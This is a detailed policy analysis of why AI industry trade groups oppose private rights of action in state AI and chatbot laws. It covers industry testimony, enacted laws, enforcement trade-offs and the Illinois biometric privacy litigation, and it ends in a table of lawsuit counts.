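# Why AI industry and trade groups oppose private rights of action in AI laws

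## What a private right of action is and which industry groups oppose it

A private right of action is a clause in a statute that lets private persons, not only the government, sue over a violation. American legislatures have long put such clauses into laws on civil rights, consumer credit and privacy. Whether to include them in AI laws now comes up constantly, mostly in the states, since Congress has passed no general AI law. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in the 2026 sessions, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup advocacy group Engine.

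Technology and business associations have fought private rights of action in many of these bills. They argue that the suits are often abusive, and their standard example is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which lets people sue over the collection of fingerprints and face scans without consent. Many of them also object to what they call a patchwork of differing state laws that one company must follow at once, and they ask Congress to override state laws with federal law, which is called preemption.

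### Who can enforce a statute

A legislature that writes a rule for companies has to decide who may take a violator to court. It can leave enforcement to a government body, usually the state attorney general (public enforcement), let private parties sue, or do both. It can also let private parties sue over some violations of a statute but not others. Under New York's general consumer protection law, for example, consumers may sue over "deceptive" practices, but only the attorney general may sue over "unfair" or "abusive" ones, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). An early version of the bill that added those last two categories would have let consumers sue over them too, but legislators dropped that provision to get the bill passed.

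Suppose a state requires every company that runs a chatbot to tell users, at the start of each conversation, that they are talking to a machine. Then a software update breaks one company's notice, and 50,000 residents each have one conversation without it.

If only the attorney general can enforce the rule, the attorney general decides whether to act on a violation. The office has limited staff and may have worse offenders to pursue. Some statutes also give the company a cure period, which is time to fix a violation before it can be penalized, and a broken notice is easy to fix. If the state sues and wins, the company pays it a civil penalty. Taxpayers fund the state's lawyers, and the 50,000 users usually receive none of the money.

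Under a private right of action, any of the 50,000 users may sue, whatever the attorney general thinks of the case. By itself, this changes very little, because a missing notice costs a user no money, so there is almost nothing to recover, and each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. Legislatures that want people to sue therefore add other terms. Statutory damages are a sum fixed by law for each violation or each person, owed without proof of a money loss. At $1,000 per violation, the user has something to win, though still less than a lawyer would charge. Fee shifting solves that problem by making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers. A class action, one lawsuit brought on behalf of many people with similar claims, then combines the claims, and 50,000 claims of $1,000 come to $50 million. If each user had twenty conversations before anyone noticed the fault,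 and a court counted every conversation as a violation, the same bug would cost $1 billion.

Injury requirements reduce a company's potential liability. Every plaintiff needs standing, a sufficient stake in the case, which in federal court means a concrete injury. State courts set their own rules, and some require less. A legislature can also write an injury requirement into the private right itself. If it doesn't, and the court allows it, people can bring no-injury suits, in which they only have to show that the statute was violated, not that the violation harmed them. In the chatbot example, an injury requirement might leave only a handful of users who were harmed because they mistook the chatbot for a person, and most of the $50 million would no longer be at stake.

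A private right of action can go almost unused or create enormous liability, depending mostly on its rules for damages, attorney's fees and injury.

### Claims that need no new clause

The lack of a private right of action in an AI statute does not by itself shield AI companies from private suits. A person harmed by a company's carelessness can already sue for negligence, and one harmed by a defective product can sue under product liability law. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool because of race has a discrimination claim, and a customer misled by false advertising may have a consumer protection claim. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538*, a 2026 law on the most advanced AI models, denies any private right of action for violations of the act, then preserves rights and remedies under existing law in the following section.

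A company that obeys an AI statute can still be sued under other laws. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a firm that meets every disclosure duty in California's chatbot law but faces a class action under wiretap law because its chatbot recorded conversations without the required consent.

A private right of action in an AI law makes some cases easier to win and sometimes allows a case that would otherwise have no legal basis. A negligence plaintiff has to persuade a court that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused real harm. An AI statute already defines the duty, so the plaintiff must prove only the breach and any injury the statute requires. Nobody could win a negligence suit over a missing chatbot notice that hurt no one. A family whose child died after months of conversations with a chatbot could sue for negligence even if the state had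 no AI law, though they might well lose.

### The opponents and what they have said

TechNet takes the broadest position. The trade association, which says its members include many of the leading developers and users of AI, has a standing AI policy that private rights of action "must be avoided". It argues that they can undermine innovation, expose businesses large and small to "abusive and frivolous litigation tactics", and strain the courts. The policy makes no exception for suits that require proof of injury or for suits without statutory damages.

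TechNet wants lawmakers to rely on existing law. For bias, it lists several statutes that already apply to AI, including the Fair Housing Act, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Individuals can sue under all three, so the policy makes most sense as an objection to new rights to sue, and it would still allow a good deal of private litigation over AI.

The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses in general, including many that buy AI tools but don't build them. On January 30, 2025, Richards (2025), a senior director at the Chamber's technology policy centre, wrote to a New Mexico legislative committee about House Bill 60, a bill on high-risk uses of AI. Richards called the bill's goal laudable but asked the committee not to pass it as drafted. The letter's first specific objection was to the private right of action, which Richards said had "a long track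 record of abuse, particularly against small businesses". Richards also objected that the bill gave too little protection to small businesses acting in good faith, that it would add to the patchwork of state laws, and that no one had determined which existing New Mexico laws already addressed the same issues.

The letter cites neither individual cases nor a count of cases as evidence for the track record of abuse. Its numbers are about small businesses' use of AI. 98% of small businesses have some tool that is "in some way AI-enabled", according to a Chamber report, and nearly three-quarters of those actively using AI say that limits on access would hurt their growth. Those figures may show that small firms have something to lose from AI regulation, but they don't show who gets sued.

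*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) is the Chamber's October 2026 testimony on ten proposals before the New York City Council. The Chamber opposed the private right of action and the whistleblower bounty (a reward for reporting violations) in two of them, Introductions 2600 and 2605, because they "may encourage speculative litigation" and raise costs without necessarily making anyone safer. The word "may" makes this claim more guarded than the one in the New Mexico letter. The Chamber also objected to combining civil penalties, private suits, bounties and possible criminal penalties across the package. It supported protecting employees and contractors who report safety concerns in good faith, but objected to paying people to report.

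Two technology-focused associations have opposed private rights of action in chatbot bills. NetChoice (2026) describes itself as a trade association of leading online businesses. In testimony on an Illinois bill in May 2026, it argued that private suits on top of enforcement by local prosecutors would make consistent compliance "effectively impossible". NetChoice also objected to a Michigan bill, even though only minors who had suffered "actual harm" could sue under it. It called the litigation risk unacceptable, citing the bill's strict liability standard and vague definitions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents a broad cross section of communications and technology firms, according to CCIA's *State Legislation*. In February 2026, CCIA (2026) warned New York legislators that the private right of action in a chatbot bill, S 9051, risked costly claims "based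 on subjective criteria".

Chamber of Progress, another technology industry association, often appears on the same side of these fights, but its letters oppose broad AI regulation without establishing a position on private rights of action. In *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, a letter to a Colorado task force, it asked for the state's 2024 AI law to be delayed and amended, arguing that existing civil rights protections already cover algorithms. The letter does not mention private suits, which the Colorado law did not allow. The association also opposed a Maryland chatbot bill in March 2026, warning in *Oppose HB 1250* that broad rules could limit residents' access to useful AI tools.

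### What legislatures have enacted

Legislatures have mostly excluded private rights of action from their broad AI laws, as the industry groups want, but have done so much less consistently in their chatbot laws.

Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The first, California's SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. New York then amended its RAISE Act to align closely with the California law, according to Engine. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same template, with annual independent audits added from 2028. The New York attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, under New York State Senate's *Section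 1427* (2026). The same section, also reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), rules out any private right of action under the article. Illinois set the same maximum penalties, and there too only the attorney general can sue for them.

Public enforcement suits laws that require AI developers to publish safety plans fairly well. A developer that publishes a defective plan endangers the public at large, and it would be hard to identify a particular user with a claim.

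Colorado is a harder case because its law concerns decisions about particular people. The 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems and never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the original act had no private right of action either, and that the attorney general must now generally offer a 60-day cure period, though not for knowing violations. The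 new law gives some people who receive an adverse decision a right to human review, but they cannot sue under the act if a company ignores that right, as the privacy advocacy group EPIC points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

Chatbot laws, by contrast, have let individuals sue. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, systems that can sustain a social relationship with a user. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person would be misled, and must maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), only a person who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue. That person can seek an injunction, lawyers' fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These are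 all the remedies in the invented example. The act itself names no public enforcer.

At least three more chatbot laws with private rights followed in 2026. Oregon's SB 1546 closely resembles the California model. Users with a loss or other injury in fact can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees, and the law does not provide for enforcement by the attorney general, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law*. Although the industry has objected to private rights elsewhere, no one publicly testified against the bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). Washington's HB 2225 works through the state's existing Consumer Protection Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026). *A View from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy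 professionals, compares HB 2225's private right to the one in Washington's earlier health data law and notes that Oregon went further by adding statutory damages. The Oregon and Washington laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

The third is California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It replaces SB 243's specific duties toward known minors with a much longer list, most of which applies from July 1, 2027. Its private right of action is narrower than SB 243's. Under the enacted text, published by the news organization CalMatters (2026), a child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can recover actual damages and lawyers' fees, but no fixed sum. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Earlier drafts allowed punitive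 damages, but legislators removed them.

Public prosecutors, by contrast, can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 50,000 children could cost an operator $250 million, even with no private suits.

SB 1119's private right of action was an exception even in California. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that every other bill in its review of the session left enforcement to public bodies, and that legislators had meanwhile abolished one private right of action under the state's wiretap law. However, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, treats the right to sue as a national trend, contrasting several of the new chatbot laws with earlier broad AI laws that relied mainly on attorneys general.

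Tennessee may belong on the list. It enacted a health care AI law with a private right of action in spring 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Engine also reports a second Tennessee law, SB 1493, with $150,000 in damages for private plaintiffs and felony penalties for training AI to do things like provide emotional support. That report may be wrong, because SB 1493 is missing from the enacted laws in Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and Engine also calls Oregon's chatbot law the first with a private right of action, although California's came months earlier. According to the same tracker, New York's S 9051, the bill CCIA objected to, had passed the legislature by August 2026 but was not yet listed among the signed laws.

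## The argument that private suits reward lawyers and that public enforcement is enough

Industry letters to legislators usually call private suits abusive without explaining how the abuse works. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen, gives the fullest published explanation. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, released it in October 2025. Goldberg and Hansen both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies. Goldberg manages its Washington office, and Hansen is an associate in its privacy and AI group.

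Goldberg and Hansen's argument is mainly about incentives. A private lawyer who makes money by enforcing a regulation will look for the violations that pay best, which may be trivial, while a government lawyer can consider whether a case is worth bringing. Goldberg and Hansen accept private suits by people seeking compensation for an injury, but they object to letting private lawyers collect what amount to fines.

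### How a small breach becomes a large settlement

In the earlier example of the missing chatbot notice, a class action puts $50 million at stake. One software update caused every violation, so a lawyer can prove all the claims with the same evidence, even if no user ever complained.

Suppose the company has a 95% chance of winning, but a trial would cost it $3 million in legal fees. Its expected loss in court is 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, so going to trial would cost about $5.5 million on average, and settling for anything less would be cheaper. Fee shifting raises that figure slightly, and it usually benefits only plaintiffs, so a company that wins still pays its own lawyers. Even if the claim were certain to fail at trial, the company would save money by settling for anything under $3 million.

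This arithmetic depends on how early a judge can end the case. If the company could get a hopeless claim dismissed by spending $50,000, it would have no reason to settle for $3 million. A vague statute makes early dismissal harder, so it can do as much to produce settlements as a large damages figure.

A small firm with 200 customers is a poor target for a class action because few people could claim damages, but its defense costs don't shrink in proportion. A lawyer can send it a letter demanding less than it would spend answering a complaint, then send the same letter to the next firm. CCIA had this risk in mind when it warned that New York's S 9051 could leave smaller companies "sued out of existence" as they were starting up.

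### The evidence from older laws

Goldberg and Hansen draw most of their evidence from statutes unrelated to AI. The federal robocall law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, lets a consumer recover up to $1,500 per unwanted call or text. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2025 they filed 507 class actions, more than double the number a year earlier.

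Those counts are good evidence that fixed damages attract lawsuits, but they don't show how many of the suits lacked merit. The largest award in the paper, $925 million against the marketing company ViSalus, came from about 1.85 million calls at the statutory minimum of $500 each. An appeals court upheld the finding that ViSalus had broken the law and ordered a review of whether the damages were constitutionally excessive. The damages set for each violation are a real problem, but it's hard to call the suit frivolous.

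Disability-access suits better support the claim that private suits reward lawyers. One self-described "tester" filed more than 600 lawsuits in five years over the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether she could sue, then dismissed the case as moot after she withdrew her claims. Under federal disability law, private plaintiffs in such cases can win a court order and lawyers' fees but no damages, so fee shifting alone can apparently sustain serial litigation.

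California had its own wave of suits under its consumer protection laws. Lawyers sued nail salons for using the same bottle of polish on several customers, and car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate". In 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property. (Goldberg and Hansen list a suit over Subway's undersized "foot-long" sandwiches among the causes of the vote, but their source for it dates from 2013.)

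Proposition 64 and the 1995 federal law on securities class actions both kept private suits but narrowed them. The 1995 law, which Goldberg and Hansen say "largely worked", made plaintiffs identify the misleading statement and show an actual loss. Their best examples of reform therefore support an injury requirement more directly than a ban on private enforcement. They would still reject new rights to sue under AI laws, because they think injured people have enough claims already.

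Federal courts have their own injury requirement. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website that had published false information about him, and the Supreme Court held that a "bare procedural violation" without concrete harm does not give a plaintiff standing. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which allowed the man to sue, though Goldberg and Hansen write that the Court ruled the case should be dismissed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses recover damages for the bureau's careless matching, but not the others. It compared people who faced a risk that never came about to a woman who drives home safely after a reckless driver swerves near her.

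Neither ruling binds state courts, so a company that defeats a no-injury suit in federal court may have to defend the same claim again in state court. Legislators who want an injury requirement in a state AI law would be wise to write it into the statute.

### California's wiretap suits

The industry's most persuasive recent evidence comes from lawsuits under a 1967 wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act. The law lets people recover $5,000 per violation without proving actual damages, and lawyers have used it to sue over ordinary website tools, including cookies and chatbots, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 690 Amended* (2026). Many of the suits rely on a 2015 amendment about "pen registers", devices that log the numbers a telephone dials. Plaintiffs argue that software does the same thing when it passes on a website visitor's IP address, the number that identifies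 a device online.

*SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, rejects much of what the industry wanted but calls the pen register statute "a poster child for abusive lawsuits". The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored the bill to curb such suits, told the committee that their number had grown from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months. It also said that in the Sacramento area, a solo lawyer had targeted about 40 plumbing, heating and air-conditioning companies on behalf of a single plaintiff, another lawyer who was not a customer of any of them. CalMatters (2026) interviewed Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family's small solar panel business faced a claim for more than $35,000.

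The law was also too unclear for defendants to get the suits dismissed cheaply. Most federal district courts in California let the pen register claims proceed, while state trial courts mostly dismissed them, and no state appeals court had published a decision on the question.

The Alliance said that in 64 health-related class actions, lawyers' fees averaged over $2 million per case, while class members averaged $17.67. This comparison needs care because the first figure is a total for each case and the second is a payment to each person. A class of 250,000 people receiving $17.67 each would collect about $4.4 million, more than its lawyers would receive at the average fee. Still, $17.67 is a very small payment to someone whose medical information a company passed on.

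The original bill went far beyond pen registers. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Lawmakers Narrow SB 690* (2026) explains that the bill would also have removed liability for wiretapping and secret recording when the technology served a "commercial business purpose". CalMatters reported that Meta, Amazon and Google backed it, while the Alliance searched court records for small-business owners who could testify. The owners had a genuine grievance, but the exemption would have covered much more serious conduct than theirs. A San Francisco jury had found Meta liable under the same act for collecting intimate health data from users of the period-tracking app Flo. The judge signaled that damages could reach $8 billion, and Meta has appealed.

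Legislators narrowed the bill to the pen register claims. The version Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 ends private suits over those claims on websites and apps, including many pending suits, but leaves the conduct illegal, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). The law does not change the older wiretapping section, which plaintiffs can use against chat tools because a chat has contents to intercept. Nelson and Paulding (2026), in *One Claim Down?*, think the unchanged provisions drive most website privacy claims, though the Assembly committee attributed most of the recent surge to pen registers. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, report that plaintiffs' firms began moving to other claims almost at once. The wiretapping claims are harder to plead because the plaintiff must allege that someone intercepted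 the contents of a message in transit.

### The case for attorneys general

An attorney general's office normally investigates before it sues. Goldberg and Hansen think this matters especially for AI, where an error may come from the developer, the business that deployed the system or the user. If an insurer's AI tool produces a discriminatory contract, investigators can trace how that happened, tell the company what to fix and publish terms that other insurers can follow. They can also give a company that acted in good faith time to cure the violation. California's attorney general said in 2021 that 75% of the companies that received cure notices under the state's consumer privacy act complied. A quick fix may well help the people affected more than a small payment years later.

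But the 75% covers only companies the office had noticed, and the main reply to Goldberg and Hansen is that the office won't notice most companies. CalMatters reported that a staff analysis for another California committee warned that the attorney general lacks the staff to police every website in the state. The Alliance for Legal Fairness itself told legislators that the attorney general had never enforced the wiretap law against online activity, which it offered as evidence that the law wasn't written for websites. But the attorney general is now the only enforcer of the pen register rules online and has brought no cases so far.

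Discretion lets a prosecutor ignore a harmless technical breach, but also a serious breach by a major employer or a political ally. Most state attorneys general are elected, and enforcement priorities can change with the officeholder. An industry that wants consistent policy might not get it from public enforcement for more than a few years at a time.

Public enforcement may also fail to deter violations. Suppose an attorney general's office pursues one violation in a hundred and lets the company cure it without a penalty. A company that cares only about money would wait for the notice, since complying early saves it nothing. Large penalties for knowing violations would reduce this problem, but Goldberg and Hansen want to limit public penalties as well. They write that the use of AI should not lead to financial penalties unless someone used it "maliciously" and caused specific, identifiable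 harm. Under that standard, an insurer that carelessly used a discriminatory tool would pay no fine. This seems to me the weakest part of their case, since they want the public to rely on attorneys general while taking away much of those officials' power to impose penalties.

EPIC wants both public and private enforcement. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill written for EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, lets attorneys general, district attorneys and municipalities sue. Users can also sue over violations of its privacy, security and disclosure rules. They can recover $5,000 for each privacy or security violation, or $5,000 in total for all disclosure violations, plus lawyers' fees, and punitive damages if the violation was reckless and knowing. If each of the 50,000 users in the chatbot example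 could claim the $5,000 for disclosure violations, the company would owe $250 million, however many conversations each user had.

The three groups give accountability as their reason. They argue that chatbots are products, and that a company should answer for the harm its chatbot does just as it would for a charger that starts a fire. They present the bill as an addition to existing law. The comparison is a good argument for compensating injured users, and a separate section of the bill makes providers liable for injuries even if they took all reasonable care. The comparison is a weaker argument for awarding $5,000 to a user who merely missed a notice. To cover that user, the bill declares that a violation is an injury in fact, which would not be enough by itself in federal court after *TransUnion*.

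A footnote to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis gives a better reason. Harms such as identity theft often occur long after the original violation, so a plaintiff who must prove harm may have no usable remedy. According to the same footnote, the violation should still involve a substantial intrusion on privacy, and the pen register claims fail that test.

### What the industry asked for in 2026

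Most of the 2026 chatbot proposals rely on attorneys general for enforcement, and a significant subset also include private rights of action, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). If the industry were concerned only about suits by people who weren't injured, it would have little reason to oppose a private right of action limited to people who were.

Rhode Island's SB 2195 would let people sue over a companion chatbot only if they claimed that a violation had led to physical injury through self-harm, or to physical or financial harm caused by another person. TechNet's *SB 2195* (2026), a letter to the state senate, asked legislators to remove this right and leave enforcement to the attorney general. It warned of "costly litigation over disputed causation and technical compliance". Causation is often hard to prove when someone has harmed themselves, and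 a company may spend heavily on defending a case it wins. But these problems are common to injury suits in general and have little to do with lawyers collecting fines for harmless mistakes. TechNet objected more broadly in Maryland, where its *HB 883 (Qi)* (2026) says that private rights of action lead to frivolous lawsuits and benefit only the litigation business.

NetChoice considers existing law sufficient, but seems to exclude product liability from it, at least for chatbots. On May 1, 2026, NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that fraud and negligence law already protects chatbot users. It was opposing HB5044, a bill with a liability rule much like EPIC's, and argued that strict product liability suits a brake pad but not a system whose outputs nobody can fully predict. Later that month it opposed another Illinois bill, SB 316, partly because of a clause that preserved existing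 remedies, "including product liability actions". The clause created no new claim, but NetChoice said it would make AI development in Illinois "economically impossible".

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those for negligence and product liability. She got that far without an AI statute, which supports the industry's claim that injured people can already sue. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeals court ruling that other families could rely on.

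In *Oppose HB 952* (2026), a letter on another Maryland chatbot bill, Chamber of Progress again raised no objection to private suits. It suggested following California's companion chatbot law more closely, although that law lets injured users sue.

### Narrower private rights

Requiring plaintiffs to show injury would address most of the complaint about trivial violations. New York's SB 7263, a bill on chatbots that give professional advice, goes further by limiting plaintiffs to actual damages and awarding lawyers' fees only for willful violations, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Almost nobody would sue over a missing notice on those terms. But someone who lost $300 because of bad advice probably couldn't find a lawyer either, unless the violation was willful. The bill also places liability on the businesses that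 deploy chatbots and excludes outside developers that only license the technology to them, so a small accounting firm could be sued over a chatbot when its supplier would not be.

A damages cap can reduce the risk that a lawsuit ruins a company. Model language from the advocacy group Public Citizen on chatbots that pass for humans allows statutory damages of up to $1,000 per person but limits a class action to $10 million. That would cut the company's exposure in the chatbot example from $50 million to $10 million, or $200 per user. A large developer could survive such a judgment, but many startups could not, and the cap would do nothing about demand letters for a few thousand dollars. A cap tied to a company's revenue would protect small firms better.

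Legislators can also exempt small firms. Vermont tried something close to this in H.121, a 2024 data privacy bill. Its private right of action covered only data brokers and companies that processed data on at least 100,000 residents, in a state of about 650,000 people. It would have started in 2027 and expired in 2029. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill, saying that the private right would make Vermont "more hostile than any other state to many businesses", as Goldberg and Hansen recount. Scott cited fear among small businesses and harm to mid-sized employers. Most of the small businesses would have fallen well below the threshold, though some mid-sized employers might have reached it. If the bill had become law, those two years would have shown how many people sue under a right this limited and which companies they sue.

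## The Illinois biometric privacy law as the industry's main example

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) has given people a nearly unlimited private right of action since 2008, and industry groups cite the results as a warning to other states. *A Bad Match* (2021), a paper from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, calls BIPA "a lesson in what not to do". It objects mainly that BIPA lets people who weren't injured sue for uncapped statutory damages and gives companies no time to fix violations before being sued.

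### What BIPA requires

Ferrero's law review comment *Identifiable to Whom?* recounts how Illinois legislators unanimously passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which had stored thousands of fingerprints from shoppers who used them to pay. People can replace a stolen password but not a fingerprint, so the legislators wanted to give them control over their biometric data before any harm occurred.

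The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. A private company that holds such data must publish a schedule for destroying it and store it with reasonable care. The company must get a person's informed consent before collecting or sharing the data, and it may not sell the data even with consent. An employer with a fingerprint time clock can meet most of these requirements with a written policy and a signed form.

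Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional (or actual damages, if higher), plus lawyers' fees. An employer that negligently skipped the form for 200 workers would owe $200,000 in damages, assuming each worker counts once. But the act didn't specify how to count repeated scans of the same finger, or whether an aggrieved person needs any injury beyond the missing consent.

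### How the courts and the legislature changed the price of a violation

In January 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that people can sue under BIPA without alleging any harm beyond the violation itself. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's fingerprint for a season pass without written consent, and his mother sued. The court reasoned that the legislature meant to protect people's power to say no, which a company takes away when it never asks. Federal appeals courts also let many BIPA plaintiffs sue, because they regarded taking biometric data without consent as a concrete invasion of privacy.

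The first BIPA trial, against the railway BNSF, ended in October 2022. BNSF had made truck drivers scan their fingerprints to enter its yards. The jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one per driver, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages but kept the finding of liability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Biggest Illinois Decisions of 2023* (2023). BNSF then settled for $75 million, or about $1,645 per driver before lawyers' fees.

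In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court issued the ruling that most alarmed businesses. It held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises under BIPA every time a company scans or transmits a person's biometric data. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain, had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a work computer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had filed a brief urging the court not to count each scan separately. Two weeks before the ruling, the court had given BIPA plaintiffs five years to sue.

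White Castle had about 9,500 current and former workers who might have claims, and it estimated its potential liability at $17 billion. Ferrero puts that at some 25 times the chain's annual revenue. It works out to about $1.8 million per worker, or roughly 1,800 scans at $1,000 a scan, which is about one a day for five years. If each worker counted only once, the total would be $9.5 million at $1,000 each or $47.5 million at $5,000, between 1% and 7% of a year's revenue.

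The same calculation applied to small firms. The Institute for Legal Reform describes a suit against Gurtler Chemicals, a family-run company with 65 employees and a biometric time clock. If each employee clocked in and out 250 days a year, the company would record 32,500 scans and face $32.5 million in potential damages. If damages were counted once per employee, the total would be $65,000.

No court awarded anything close to these sums. The *Cothron* majority said that damages under BIPA are discretionary, that nothing in the act authorized an award that would destroy a business, and that legislators should clarify what they wanted. Those remarks led to the new BNSF trial. Settlements also rose much less than theoretical liability. According to figures cited by Ferrero, the average award in workplace settlements rose by about a quarter, from $838 per class member before the two 2023 rulings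 to $1,049 afterwards.

In August 2024, Illinois amended BIPA so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, for which that person can recover at most once. Many businesses opposed the amendment because they thought it didn't go far enough. The amendment still treats collection and disclosure as separate violations, and it counts disclosures to each recipient separately, so a worker whose employer collected a fingerprint and sent it to an outside vendor may still have more than one claim.

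The amendment didn't say whether it covered pending cases, and several federal trial judges held that it did not. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed them in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not companies' duties, and that Illinois law applies such changes retroactively. But the court was only predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, as Hutchinson notes in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. If Illinois judges disagree, plaintiffs in older state court suits could still bring claims for every scan.

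### Who received the money

The industry's best-known statistics on BIPA come from *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023), by an economist at the technology association Chamber of Progress. The paper reported that individuals received an average of $506 per case, while plaintiffs' law firms averaged $11.5 million each.

Harger searched a legal database in November 2022 and found 677 cases, 381 in state court and 296 in federal court. About 88% concerned workplace timekeeping. She set those aside and, after removing duplicates, had 121 consumer cases left. The two averages come from settlements in only eight of these consumer cases, so they don't describe what workers or their lawyers received in the timekeeping cases.

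Harger's averages also compare one person's payment with a firm's entire fee, as do the California figures on health-related class actions. The same averages can fit very different splits of the money. If 100,000 people each receive $506, they collect $50.6 million, and a firm's $11.5 million fee is less than a fifth of the combined total. If only 5,000 people receive $506, they collect about $2.5 million, and the same fee is more than four-fifths of the total.

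The lawyers' share of the settlement is more informative. Harger found that it was typically 20% to 40%. In the largest case, a $650 million settlement over Facebook's face recognition, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15%, and class members received about $350 each. In a $25 million settlement with the payroll company ADP, the Institute for Legal Reform reports, the lawyers took 35% and people who filed claims got about $375. These fees are large, but they left most of the money in both cases for the class and administrative costs.

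A less famous figure in Harger's study supports the industry's argument better. According to court documents, the median share of class members who file a claim in BIPA cases is 9%, and those who don't file usually get nothing. The payments reach several hundred dollars partly because most class members don't file.

The study can't show how many suits were frivolous. About 57% of the consumer cases ended in dismissal, but Harger points out that a dismissal can reflect a bad claim or a private settlement. Private settlements rarely appear in court records, so she probably underestimated the total paid to plaintiffs and lawyers.

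### How many suits BIPA produced

Harger's study is also the source of a widely repeated claim that filings rose by 1,400% after *Rosenbach*, from 9 in 2018 to 134 in 2019. Other counts also show a large increase, but from a much higher starting point. The Institute for Legal Reform reprinted one by the law firm Holland & Knight. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), produced for the consulting firm Analysis Group, gives another, covering 909 federal cases filed between January 2015 and September 2024.

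| Count | Courts | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harger | State and federal | 9 | 134 | 209 |
| Holland & Knight, in Institute for Legal Reform | Illinois state | 74 | 286 | 95 |
| Holland & Knight, in Institute for Legal Reform | Federal | 27 | 82 | 153 |
| Fensom and colleagues | Federal | 12 | not stated | 173 |

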